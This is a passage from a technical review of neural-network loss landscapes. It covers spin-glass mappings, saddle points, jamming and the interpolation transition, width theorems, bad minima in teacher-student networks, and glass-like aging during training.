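Six months earlier, in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) had also concluded from similar theory that poor minima are rare, but they argued that saddles are a serious obstacle. Flat regions surround many saddles, and a training run that crosses such a region slowly can look as if it has reached a minimum.

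They started from a result that Bray and Dean published in 2007 for random Gaussian functions of many variables. In these functions, as in the p-spin model, the height of a stationary point rises with the fraction of its Hessian eigenvalues that are negative, and nearly all the points lie close to a single curve. Minima have no negative eigenvalues, so they occur only near the bottom.

Dauphin and colleagues looked for the same curve in small networks trained on shrunken images. They used Newton's method, which can converge to saddles as well as minima. For the handwritten digits, they started 100 searches near weights from various stages of 20 training runs and another 100 from random weights. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they trained 100 networks for between 10 and 300 passes through the data and searched for stationary points near the saved weights. In both cases, the points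 lay along a rising curve. As in the theory, the Hessian's eigenvalues shifted towards negative values when the error increased, but their distribution was not a semicircle, and many were close to zero.

The optimiser they proposed, saddle-free Newton, changes how far each step goes along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Gradient descent takes a step proportional to the slope, so it moves slowly where the curvature is weak. Newton's method divides the slope by the eigenvalue, which speeds up flat directions but reverses the step where the eigenvalue is negative. Saddle-free Newton divides by the absolute value instead:

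$$\Delta w = -|\mathcal H|^{-1}\nabla\mathcal L ,$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the Hessian with all its eigenvalues made positive. Take the loss $5x^2-y^2$, which has a saddle at the origin, and start at $x=1$, $y=0.1$. Newton's method jumps straight to the saddle. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves to $x=0$, $y=0.12$, and saddle-free Newton to $x=0$, $y=0.2$, so it gets away from the saddle faster.

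The full Hessian is too large to compute for a big network, so Dauphin and colleagues worked in a subspace of 500 directions. They tested saddle-free Newton on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with seven hidden layers. Stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Saddle-free Newton continued from there and reached 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69. It also made further progress on a small recurrent network that processed text one character at a time and whose training had stalled.

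These results show that the loss could still fall after the runs stalled, but they do not establish that saddles caused the stalls. Saddle-free Newton also speeds up movement along directions that curve slightly upwards, so it would help in a long, gently sloping valley as well. On the recurrent network, however, a version of Newton's method that cannot exploit negative curvature gave little improvement, which points to saddles.

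The measured curve is open to a more basic objection. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that searches of this kind can stop where the slope is not zero. The searches try to minimise the squared length of the gradient, $g=\tfrac12\lVert\nabla\mathcal L\rVert^2$, whose own gradient is

$$\nabla g=\mathcal H\,\nabla\mathcal L .$$

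The gradient of the squared gradient norm is zero at a stationary point, but also wherever the function has no curvature along its gradient, as on a straight slope. In one dimension, the function $\tfrac14x^4-3x^2+9x$ has a single stationary point, at $x=-3$. A search that minimizes the squared gradient norm can still settle near $x=1.41$, where the curvature is zero and the slope is about 3.3.

Frye and colleagues first tested a method of this type on a linear network, whose stationary points are known exactly. It recovered the correct relation between loss and negative eigenvalues when they set a strict limit on the remaining gradient, but gave a false one when the limit was loose. On a nonlinear network, the method showed no sign of converging to true stationary points, yet the points where it stopped produced a curve much like the published ones. Dauphin and colleagues had reported no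 limit on the gradient, so their curve may describe sloping regions and is not firm evidence about saddles.

Even at a true stationary point, counting negative eigenvalues can fail to distinguish a saddle from a minimum. Kawaguchi proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) that linear networks with two or more hidden layers have saddles without any negative eigenvalue. One example is the loss $(w_1w_2w_3-1)^2$ at the origin, where all second derivatives vanish even though the loss falls if all three weights increase. Gradient descent leaves such a saddle very slowly.

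### What the mapping leaves out

In *Open Problem* (2015), Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether some could be dropped. The assumptions are a problem partly because of what they remove.

As Kawaguchi pointed out, the mapping to a spin glass removes the correct labels from the problem. In the hinge loss, the labels only change the sign of a random quantity that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so they don't affect its statistics. A network would have the same kind of loss landscape whether it learned true labels or random ones. The mapping also replaces the images with independent random numbers, so networks learning digits and faces would have the same kind of landscape too. It therefore cannot explain why one dataset is harder to learn than another.

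The mapped loss also lacks the conflict between training examples that causes the frustration in Gardner's problem. It is the loss on a single random input, which a real network could easily fit. The frustration in the mapped loss comes from treating that input's paths through the network as independent.

In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption that all paths are active independently and with equal probability. If it held, every neuron would be active for about the same share of inputs. In rectified networks trained to classify at least 97 percent of test digits correctly, this share varied widely from neuron to neuron. It varied much less in a fully connected network with random weights and random inputs. The assumption is therefore more plausible before training than at the end of training,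 when the minima matter.

Even if every assumption held, the band would not show how long descent takes. The functions $w^2$ and $w^2/1{,}000{,}000$ both have a single minimum at zero, but gradient descent with the same step size needs about a million times as many steps on the second. Cugliandolo and Kurchan's separate dynamical theory gives the speed for the p-spin model, but its results conflict with the mapping to neural networks. In the theory, a quench stops near the threshold, whereas *Comparing Dynamics* reports that the training loss of large networks approaches its lowest possible value. This suggests that the bottom of a network's loss landscape has a different shape from the p-spin model's.

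### Weaker assumptions and measured Hessians

Choromanska and colleagues divided the assumptions more finely, into seven, when they posed the open problem. Kawaguchi answered part of it by discarding five of them and keeping only a weaker form of the assumption that paths are active at random. The squared loss of the averaged output then reduces to that of a deep linear network, in which every local minimum is a global minimum. This conclusion is stronger and rests on weaker assumptions, but it does not support the original picture, because without the discarded assumptions the loss is no longer a spin glass and has no band of slightly inferior minima.

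Baskerville and colleagues kept most of the assumptions but removed the restriction to rectified units. They approximated other activation functions with piecewise-linear ones, which adds a non-random polynomial to the energy of the glass. The number of stationary points grows at the same exponential rate, and the activation function affects only finer corrections. This shows that the mapping does not depend on one type of unit. But the choice of activation function can strongly affect training in practice, so a theory that hardly depends on it leaves out something important.

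The band is less clearly defined when the mapping is extended to other architectures. Residual networks have connections that skip layers, so their paths differ in length. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) relates them to mixed spin glasses, although it states that the original assumptions "do not hold". Folena and colleagues later found that the threshold of a mixed model does not cleanly separate saddles from minima, so results for the pure model do not carry over to residual networks, even if one accepts the mapping.

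If the p-spin model applies to real networks, the eigenvalues of their Hessians should form a semicircle, and this can be tested without relying on the derivation. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) compared measured spectra with those of standard random matrices and found clear disagreement. Other measurements that Baskerville and colleagues cite show a few very large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero.

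At a finer scale the agreement is much better. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, studied local statistics, such as the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. If $s$ is a gap divided by the average gap, then for large symmetric random matrices its probability density is close to

$$P(s)=\frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}.$$

Small gaps are rare because the eigenvalues repel one another. By this formula, fewer than 1 percent of gaps are shorter than a tenth of the average, compared with nearly 10 percent for independently placed eigenvalues. The Hessians matched the random-matrix statistics across several architectures and datasets. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) reports indirect evidence for the same behaviour in networks too large for their eigenvalues to be calculated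 exactly.

This agreement shows that random matrices can describe some properties of real Hessians, but it gives little support to the spin-glass mapping. Wigner used the same matrices to explain the spacing of energy levels in atomic nuclei, which are not spin glasses. The argument for a band depends on the overall shape of the spectrum and the position of its edge, where the measurements disagree with the model.

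Later work relies less on the mapping. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) describes a shift from deriving explicit links to using glass-like models as a manageable setting for studying gradient descent. The 2026 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* keeps the idea that stationary points at high loss tend to be saddles, but notes that the assumptions behind the mapping "remain unverified for practical architectures". For networks with many more weights than they need, it describes the bottom of the landscape as wide, connected valleys instead of separate minima. *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (2026) cites the mapping as background and applies the p-spin model to the internal representations of an autoencoder with fixed decoder weights.

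## The view that extra parameters remove the bad minima

In the spin-glass mapping of Choromanska and colleagues, the landscape keeps its band of inferior minima however large the network becomes. A rival explanation is based on the number of training examples, which the mapping leaves out. If a network has too few weights per example, it cannot fit all the examples at once, and descent stops at a positive loss. Once it has enough weights to fit them all, the landscape changes qualitatively and no longer traps descent above zero loss. The boundary between the two regimes is called the interpolation transition.

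Discussions of this view often merge three claims that rest on different evidence: that a large enough network has no bad minima, that it has some but training rarely reaches them, and that low-loss paths connect all the good minima. A landscape without bad minima can still have several separate minima that are equally good, and bad minima can exist even when the good ones are all connected.

### From soft spheres to training data

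Jamming is the transition at which crowded particles form a rigid but disordered solid. One example is a system of soft spheres of radius $R$ that repel one another only when they overlap. If the centres of spheres $i$ and $j$ are a distance $r_{ij}$ apart, their overlap is $\Delta_{ij}=2R-r_{ij}$, and the energy is the sum of $\tfrac12\Delta_{ij}^2$ over all pairs with positive overlap. At low density the spheres can move until none overlap, so the energy falls to zero, but above a critical density some overlaps always remain.

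Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, pointed out that a squared version of the hinge loss has the same form. For $P$ patterns with labels $y_\mu=\pm1$ and a network output $f$, it is

$$\mathcal L=\frac1P\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\tfrac12\max(0,\Delta_\mu)^2,\qquad \Delta_\mu=\epsilon-y_\mu f(x_\mu;w).$$

A pattern is unsatisfied when $\Delta_\mu$ is positive, meaning the network either gets it wrong or gets it right by less than the margin $\epsilon$. Fitting a pattern corresponds to separating two spheres, and the constraint density $P/N$ to the packing density. The more common cross-entropy loss resembles a long-range repulsion. It never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, which makes the transition less sharp. The choice of loss made little difference to performance. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a modern network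 had a test error of 3.72 percent with cross-entropy and between 3.61 and 3.82 percent with the hinge loss.

In *Out-of-equilibrium dynamical mean-field equations for the perceptron model*, Agoritsas, Biroli and colleagues (2017) explain the analogy's simple geometric form for a single neuron with continuous weights. The weight vector is a particle on a sphere in $N$ dimensions, and each pattern is a fixed obstacle at a random position. The particle overlaps an obstacle when the pattern's stability is below the required margin.

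Franz and Parisi (2015), in *The simplest model of jamming*, showed that how this system jams depends on the sign of the margin. With a positive margin, each obstacle covers more than half of the sphere, and the free region is convex, as in Gardner's problem. With a negative margin, which tolerates small errors, each obstacle covers less than half, and the free region can break into separate pieces. In this negative-margin case, the number of contacts at jamming equals the number of weights, and the smallest gaps and forces follow power laws with exponents 0.413 and 0.423, the same as for hard spheres in high dimensions.

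According to *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017), the perceptron with a negative margin is always glassy at the point where its solutions run out. The landscape is simple only at lower constraint densities. In descent simulations with three patterns per weight, Franz and Parisi could satisfy every pattern only after lowering the margin to about $-0.43$, although they expected solutions to exist at higher margins. The point at which training first fails can therefore differ from the storage capacity.

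### Counting constraints

Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, give a counting argument for why bad minima should disappear in larger networks. Suppose that training has stopped at a minimum where $N_\Delta$ patterns remain unsatisfied. The Hessian of the loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal H=\frac1P\sum_{\mu\ \rm unsatisfied}\nabla\Delta_\mu\nabla\Delta_\mu^{\top}+\frac1P\sum_{\mu\ \rm unsatisfied}\Delta_\mu\,\nabla^2\Delta_\mu .$$

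The first part never curves downwards. Each unsatisfied pattern stiffens at most one direction in weight space, so at least $N-N_\Delta$ directions stay flat. The second part comes from the curvature of the network's output and curves downwards in some number $N_-$ of directions. If $N_-$ is larger than $N_\Delta$, the flat directions of the first part and the downward directions of the second add up to more than $N$, so they must have a direction in common. The loss falls along that direction, which is impossible at a minimum. Every smooth minimum with positive loss therefore satisfies

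$$P\ \ge\ N_\Delta\ \ge\ N_- .$$

If $N_-$ is a fixed fraction $C_0$ of the weights, such minima can exist only for $N\le P/C_0$. Geiger and colleagues measured $C_0\approx0.43$ for networks with a smooth activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, which rules out bad minima above about 2.3 weights per pattern. For rectified linear units $C_0$ is one half, but the loss also has V-shaped kinks where minima can form. These kinks stabilise between 21 and 25 percent of the directions, leaving about a quarter unstable, so the limit rises to four weights per pattern.

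A second counting argument bounds $N_\Delta$ from above. As a growing network approaches the transition, its loss and every positive $\Delta_\mu$ tend to zero. Each condition $\Delta_\mu=0$ is one equation, and $N$ weights cannot in general satisfy more than $N$ independent equations. The number of unsatisfied patterns per weight must therefore lie between about a quarter and one just before the network can fit every pattern, and drop abruptly to zero when it can. For spheres, the second part of the Hessian has negative curvature in every direction, so the ratio must be exactly one. Ellipses and deep networks can jam with fewer contacts, which leaves many flat directions at the transition.

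The argument depends on a value of $C_0$ measured at the start and end of training, so it is not a proof. A non-rigorous calculation supports the value of one half for rectified units and random data, but nobody has shown that this value holds at every setting of the weights. The count also includes only weights that affect the output, though nearly all weights did in the networks tested.

### Where the transition occurs

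To locate the transition, Geiger and colleagues started with networks large enough to fit random patterns with random labels and narrowed them until training failed. The minimum number of weights needed grew in proportion to the number of patterns and hardly depended on depth. With about 8,000 weights, training reached zero loss at up to 2.8 patterns per weight. Above 2.9, the number of unsatisfied patterns jumped from zero to roughly 6,000, or about 0.75 per weight. Between 2.8 and 2.9, the runs had not settled after ten million steps.

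These networks needed only about 0.35 weights per pattern, roughly one eleventh of the limit of four. Between these two values, the counting argument allows bad minima, yet training did not end in one. The argument can therefore account for the success of very large networks, but not for that of much smaller ones.

The structure of the data matters too. Geiger and colleagues reduced images of handwritten digits to ten numbers each and trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones. The transition was again abrupt, with about 0.5 unsatisfied patterns per weight, but the networks needed far fewer weights than for random data, and that number seemed to grow more slowly than the number of images. The counting argument gives the same limit for any data with the same $C_0$, so it doesn't explain this difference.

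The location of the transition shifted slightly with the training algorithm. Geiger and colleagues took this as a sign that networks just below the transition are stuck in local minima, since whether solutions exist does not depend on the algorithm. Near the transition, the values of $\Delta_\mu$ also followed power laws, with exponents of about 0.2 and 0.3. In packings of spheres, such laws accompany a hierarchy of minima and sudden rearrangements, so the landscape may be glassy close to the transition even if it is simple far from it. No theory yet explains the exponents for networks.

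Spigler and colleagues enlarged a network trained on 50,000 digit images and found that its test error first fell, then rose to a sharp peak at the transition, then slowly fell again. Stopping the training early removed the peak. Adding weights beyond the transition thus made training easier without harming performance on new images.

### Theorems on width

Rigorous results avoid the assumption about $C_0$, but most require much wider networks. They concern sublevel sets, which contain all the weights whose loss is at most a given value. If every sublevel set is connected, a path leads from any weights to any others with lower loss without ever rising above the starting loss. The landscape then has no bad valleys, and all the global minima are connected.

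Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, proved that the sublevel sets of a linear network are connected if every hidden layer is wider than the smaller of the input and output layers. So for digit images with 784 pixels and ten classes, 11 units per hidden layer are enough. The proof assumes the squared loss, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* notes that the absence of bad minima in linear networks does not extend to cross-entropy.

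Freeman and Bruna also showed that rectified units behave differently. For a network with two hidden units, they constructed data for which a barrier separates two good minima. The minima differ only in the order of the hidden units, and the loss at both is almost zero. Every path between them passes through a point where the units' weight vectors are parallel and the loss is at least 1/2.

Widening a network lowers the loss barriers between solutions. For one hidden layer of $m$ rectified units and $n$ inputs, Freeman and Bruna proved that any two solutions of equal loss are connected by a path along which the loss rises by at most order $m^{-1/n}$. The theorem applies to the average loss over all possible data, with a penalty on large weights. The bound is very weak for images because they have many inputs. Halving it takes 1,024 times as many units with ten inputs and about $10^{236}$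 times as many with 784.

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves exact connectivity for networks that are wide enough relative to the number of training examples. If one hidden layer has more units than training examples, the loss has no bad valleys. If the first hidden layer has twice as many units as examples, every sublevel set is connected. These results cover deep, fully connected networks with any convex loss, but they require later layers to become narrower and activation functions to be strictly increasing. Leaky rectified units meet the second condition because they keep a small slope for negative inputs.

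The reason is clearest in a network with a single hidden layer and at least as many hidden units as training examples. One can first change the hidden layer's weights, without changing the network's outputs, until the units' responses to the examples are linearly independent. The output weights can then produce any desired outputs on the training set, and moving the outputs in a straight line towards better ones never raises a convex loss.

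*A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduced the width needed for connectivity from $2P$ to $P+1$. With $P+1$ units, at least one is redundant, because $P$ examples allow only $P$ independent sets of responses. The other units can take over its contribution, which leaves it free to move. Like the empty square in a sliding puzzle, the free unit allows the others to be rearranged without raising the loss.

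With only $P$ units, the good minima can be disconnected even though the landscape has no bad valleys, so connectivity is the stronger property. But the example that shows this needs at least as many linearly independent label vectors as hidden units, and therefore at least as many outputs. A classifier with ten classes and hundreds of hidden units does not meet this condition.

The table applies each result to 70,000 digit images of 784 pixels in ten classes, except that the last row uses the ten-number images and the two-class task of Geiger and colleagues.

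| Network | Conclusion | Size required | Size for 70,000 digit images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, squared loss | No bad valleys; good minima connected | Hidden layers wider than the input or the output, whichever is smaller | 11 units per layer |
| One hidden layer of rectified units | Barriers shrink with width | No fixed width | $10^{236}$ times as many units to halve the bound |
| Deep, with leaky units | No bad valleys | One hidden layer wider than the number of examples | 70,001 units in that layer |
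| Deep, with leaky units | Good minima connected | First hidden layer wider than the number of examples | 70,001 units in that layer |
| Deep, with rectified units | No bad minima (counting argument, unproved) | More than four weights per example | About 260 units in each of five hidden layers |

Networks that train well can be far narrower than these theorems require. One of Geiger and colleagues' networks had 30 units per layer and 3,900 weights. At 2.8 patterns per weight, a network of this size can fit about 11,000 random patterns, but the theorems would require a layer of about 11,000 units for that many patterns. The theorems are correct, but they do not explain why a network this narrow trains well.

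Even where the theorems apply, they do not guarantee that gradient descent succeeds, as Nguyen acknowledges. Suppose that a network of ordinary rectified units has one very wide hidden layer, and that every unit in it outputs zero for every training example because its bias is too negative. The hidden weights and output weights then have zero gradient, so descent does not change them. Yet setting the output weights to zero and then reactivating the hidden units would leave the loss unchanged, and adjusting the output weights to fit the data would then lower it to zero. Descent can thus remain stuck on a plateau even when the landscape has no bad valleys. Geiger and colleagues make an exception for such cases, since almost none of the weights affect the output, and they expect sensible initial weights to avoid these cases.

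### Paths between trained networks

Experiments suggest that good minima are connected at much smaller widths than the theorems require. Freeman and Bruna trained pairs of networks from different random weights to the same loss, then looked for a path between them. The loss usually rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights, so they took a point on that line and trained the network from there until its loss was low enough. They repeated this on each new segment until the loss stayed below a chosen level along the whole path.

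This worked for every dataset and architecture they tried, except one example they had designed to fail. The tests included image classifiers for digits and for CIFAR-10, and a recurrent network that predicted the next word in a text. At high loss the paths were almost straight. At lower loss they became longer and needed more intermediate points, and those for CIFAR-10 were already strongly curved at a test accuracy of 80 percent. Connected regions can therefore be winding and narrow. The *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* review cites several later studies that also found paths of near-zero loss between separately trained networks.

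These paths are hard to reconcile with a glass that has high barriers between its low-lying states, so they are evidence against applying the p-spin picture to the bottom of the landscape. They are much weaker evidence that bad minima are absent, because each path connects two networks that trained successfully, and the method does not cover the places where an unsuccessful run would stop.

### Minima that survive extra units

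In 2018 Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir gave a computer-assisted proof that bad local minima exist in some networks with one hidden layer of rectified units. They studied a student network that learns from a teacher of the same form, with Gaussian inputs. The student can match the teacher exactly, yet its loss has local minima above zero. Safran, Shamir and a co-author later proved that adding a unit can turn such minima into saddles.

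Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, calculated what these minima look like and how often training reaches them. The teacher has $M$ hidden units and the student has $K$, and each network sums its units' outputs. Because the inputs are Gaussian, the average loss depends only on the overlaps among the units' weight vectors. This reduces the search for minima to a small set of equations, which are exact for any number of inputs.

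The minima form families according to how many student units point against the teacher's units. The other student units adjust their lengths and directions to compensate for the error, which holds the misdirected units in place. Each family has its own loss, so the final losses of many training runs fall into discrete bands.

Huang and colleagues then ran gradient descent with very small steps from 10,000 random starts, using a teacher with 17 units. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in each family.

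| Misdirected units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect match) | 13.09 | 59.29 | 99.63 |
| 1 | 27.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 29.05 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 18.94 | 10.83 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 0.00 |

One extra unit eliminates the family of bad minima with a single misdirected unit. Families with two or more misdirected units remain, but in a new form that adding an inactive unit to an old minimum cannot produce. With two extra units, bad minima still exist, but almost no run reaches them. In the paper's comparison of training methods, gradient descent with 19 units has a lower success rate of 77.50 percent, and 99.48 percent when the student also trains its output weights. The success rate clearly rises with width, but its exact value at 19 units is uncertain.

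These results refute the claim that any network with more units than it needs has no bad minima. They support the weaker claim that training rarely reaches the bad minima, at least for this kind of teacher and for random starts. They do not contradict the counting argument, because "extra" means something different here. Huang and colleagues compare the student's width with the teacher's and average the loss over all possible inputs, which is equivalent to having unlimited patterns. The counting argument and Nguyen's theorems require the network's size to exceed a limit set by the number of patterns, which no finite network can do when the patterns are unlimited.

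Knowing the minima is also not enough to predict how often training reaches them. Urbani (2024) argues in *Statistical physics of complex systems* that landscape calculations are informative but cannot predict where an algorithm will end, because nobody knows how much weight to give each minimum. Huang and colleagues' classification of the minima does not give the sizes of the basins of attraction, so they obtained their percentages by following the dynamics from many starting points.

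## Do real networks slow down as glasses do?

The views described so far differ in how they predict the weights will move during training. If the loss landscape resembles the energy landscape of the p-spin model, training should age as that model does after a quench and stop above the lowest loss. If extra weights remove the bad minima or make them hard to find, glassy motion should appear only in networks too small to fit their data. Three experimental studies have tracked the weights of networks during training. Their results agree that small networks age, but seem to conflict for large ones.

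### Aging during the descent

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained four kinds of network on standard image collections. The simplest had one hidden layer of 10,000 rectified units, and Freeman and Bruna's work on wide layers suggested that its loss landscape would have no barriers. The others were a fully connected network with about 90,000 weights, a small convolutional network (one that scans an image with reusable filters) with about 60,000, and an 18-layer residual network with about 20 million. They trained all four by stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size, and continued most runs long after the network had classified every training image correctly.

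The loss passed through three regimes. Up to a time $t_1$ it hardly changed. Between $t_1$ and a later time $t_2$ it fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in training time lowered it by about the same amount. After $t_2$ it was close to zero and fell much more slowly. In several networks, the loss in the middle regime fell even more slowly than the power law of the p-spin model.

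To find out whether the weights aged, Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured the mean-square displacement for many waiting times $t_w$. Stochastic gradient descent complicates this test because its noise changes during training. Suppose that the weights simply wander at random on flat ground and that the strength of the noise falls as $D_0/t$. Their displacement is then

$$\Delta(t_w,t_w+t)=\int_{t_w}^{t_w+t}\frac{D_0}{u}\,du=D_0\ln\!\left(1+\frac{t}{t_w}\right).$$

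This depends only on $t/t_w$, which is the signature of perfect aging, although the landscape has no features at all. An experimenter therefore has to correct for the noise before blaming the landscape. The study measured the noise as the variance of the slopes that single training images produce,

$$D=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{s=1}^{P}\frac1M\,\lvert\nabla\mathcal L_s-\nabla\mathcal L\rvert^2 ,$$

for $P$ images and $M$ weights, and divided each displacement curve by the value of $D$ at its waiting time. For the random walk above, the corrected curve is $t_w\ln(1+t/t_w)$, which equals $t$ as long as $t$ is much smaller than $t_w$. The correction thus removes the false aging at short times but not at long ones.

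With this correction, the curves still depended on the waiting time $t_w$ when it lay between $t_1$ and $t_2$, and older networks took longer to move a given distance. For waiting times beyond $t_2$, the curves coincided, so the motion no longer depended on the network's age, apart from changes in the strength of the noise. The weights were then diffusing near the bottom of the landscape. The p-spin model, in contrast, keeps aging while its energy approaches the final value.

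The displacement curves also differed in shape. In the p-spin model, the curves for all waiting times share an initial rise and a plateau, but the large networks showed neither. The network with 10,000 hidden units aged like the rest even though nobody expected barriers in its landscape, so barrier crossing is an unlikely cause of the slowing. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attributed it to a growing number of flat directions. They based this on earlier measurements of the Hessian, since they did not track its eigenvalues themselves.

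They then cut the simplest network from 10,000 hidden units to 10 and trained it on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Its loss levelled off well above zero. Its displacement curves now coincided at short times and separated later according to the waiting time, much as in the p-spin model. They conjectured from this single comparison that there is a phase transition between large networks that learn easily and small ones whose dynamics is glassy. They left open whether the small network had good weights that training would have found after an enormous time, or no good weights at all.

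### Learning times near the interpolation transition

The conjecture concerns a transition, but Baity-Jesi and colleagues had examined only networks far from it on either side. Hertz and Tyrcha (2025), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, approached it in small steps. Their networks learned to predict the next chord in Bach's four-part chorales. Each chord lists which of 54 notes are sounding, and 80 chorales supplied 4,597 transitions from one chord to the next. The networks were recurrent, meaning that units within a layer also receive signals from one another's previous state, which gives the network a memory of earlier chords.

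Hertz and Tyrcha trained networks with one, two and five hidden layers and varied the width $w$, the number of units per layer. They recorded how long each network took to reach a target loss. They measured time $\tau$ as the sum of the step sizes, so that a run does not look slower just because it uses smaller steps. The strictest target, 0.01 bits per note and chord, corresponds to about 99.9 percent accuracy.

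When they plotted the inverse of the learning time against width, the points lay close to a straight line that reached zero at a positive width. This means that

$$\tau\approx\frac{A}{w-w_c},$$

where $A$ is a constant and $w_c$ is the critical width at which the time diverges. For the target of 0.01 the critical width was about 110 with one hidden layer, 64 with two and 36 with five. In terms of weights, these networks have 20,890, 18,080 and 15,040, so deeper networks needed fewer. Easier targets had smaller critical widths. By extrapolating to zero loss, Hertz and Tyrcha placed the interpolation transition of the two-layer networks near a width of 68.

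With two hidden layers and the target of 0.01, the critical width is 64.2. The law predicts that a network of width 68, which is 3.8 units above the critical width, should take $25.8/3.8\approx6.8$ times as long to reach the target as one of width 90, which is 25.8 units above it. The factor rises to 14 at width 66 and 32 at width 65, and at width 64 the network should never reach the target. The law also predicts that with 66 units per layer, a five-layer network would learn easily and a one-layer network would fail.

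The divergence also matters less as networks grow. If the computation per training step rises as $w^2$, the total computation needed to reach the target is proportional to $w^2/(w-w_c)$, which is smallest at $w=2w_c$. The network that takes the least computation to train would therefore have a width of about 128 and show little critical slowing down. This assumes that the law holds that far from the transition, which is uncertain because the measured points curve slightly.

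Two checks support the result. A second set of chorales gave almost the same critical widths, and the near-linear relation reappeared when Hertz and Tyrcha used the quadratic hinge loss with ordinary gradient descent, which has no batch noise. However, each $w_c$ comes from extrapolating a fitted curve, because nobody can train a network at the critical width for an infinite time.

Hertz and Tyrcha pointed out that spin-glass models slow down in this way at the edge of their glass phase. But a single neuron with continuous weights also slows down in this way, and it has no glass phase at zero margin. For a fixed number of patterns, the learning time that Horner and Bethge measured is proportional to $N/(N-N_c)$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $N_c$ is the smallest number that can fit the patterns. This divergence has the same form as in the chorale networks. We therefore cannot tell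 from learning times above the transition whether there is a glass below it.

### Aging on both sides of the transition

To answer that question, Hertz and Tyrcha ran two-layer networks of widths 30, 68 and 90 for up to 3.2 million steps. They saved the weights at waiting times of 80, 160, 320, 640 and 1,280, in units of $\tau$, and continued each run for at least three times the waiting time. To correct for noise, they divided each small increase in displacement by the noise at that moment, whereas Baity-Jesi and colleagues had used a single value for the whole curve. Hertz and Tyrcha's correction completely removes the false aging in the random walk with fading noise.

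The table gives the results. The decay exponent $a$ describes how the loss approaches its final value $L_\infty$, through $\mathcal L-L_\infty\propto\tau^{-a}$.

| Width | Final loss (bits) | Decay exponent | Do the displacement curves depend only on $\tau/\tau_w$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (too small) | 0.1265 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 68 (near the transition) | about 0.002 | 0.83 | Only up to a waiting time of 640 |
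| 90 (large enough) | about 0.0035 | 1.16 | Only approximately, and not at waiting times of 640 and 1,280 |

At width 30 the curves for all waiting times collapsed onto a single function of $\tau/\tau_w$, as they do in several solvable spin glasses. The noise grew during training, so fading noise cannot explain the collapse. At width 90 the collapse held roughly for young networks but failed for old ones. It failed at about the time the loss made its final approach to its lowest value, near $\tau=1{,}000$. The large networks in the earlier study had stopped aging at the corresponding stage.

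The decay exponents show how much the transition affects the end of training. Reducing the remaining excess loss by a factor of ten multiplies the total running time by about 84 for a network of width 30 and by about 7 for one of width 90. For the p-spin model, which has an exponent of 2/3, the factor is 32.

A system outside its glass phase should settle exponentially, so the power law at width 90 is hard to reconcile with the glass picture. Hertz and Tyrcha acknowledge that spin-glass theory does not explain it. They argue that the theory applies only to waiting times longer than every other timescale in the system, and that a large network reaches such waiting times only when learning is finished. If so, the network's earlier aging is a long transient and the network is not a glass. Power-law decay of the loss can also arise in models without any disorder.

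### Langevin dynamics after training

Kerr Winter and Janssen compared networks with structural glasses such as window glass, in which particles obstruct one another. They trained about ten thousand networks, many of them for more than a hundred hours of processor time. The task was to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 60,000 images that they had reduced to ten numbers each. The networks had six hidden layers of 30 to 82 rectified units, which gives between 4,830 and 34,522 weights. The loss was the quadratic hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights,

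$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\rm data}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lvert\mathbf W\rvert^2 .$$

They first mapped how the end point of training depends on the number of weights and the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the final loss dropped from about $10^{-2}$ to about $10^{-10}$ at roughly 0.18 weights per image. This drop is the interpolation transition, which occurs at about half the 0.35 weights per pattern that Geiger and colleagues needed for random data. Even with more weights than this, runs from some starting weights failed to reach zero loss. Adding any penalty removes the transition, because the penalty tilts the flat regions of zero loss.

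A second transition occurs when the penalty varies. Above a threshold of $\lambda\approx0.03$, every network ended with all its weights at zero, so it output zero for every image and had a hinge loss of exactly 1/2. Below that threshold, the networks ended at many different points with lower losses. Physicists use the term "topology trivialisation transition" for such a change from many minima to one as a quadratic penalty grows. It was already known in models of elastic materials and large ecosystems.

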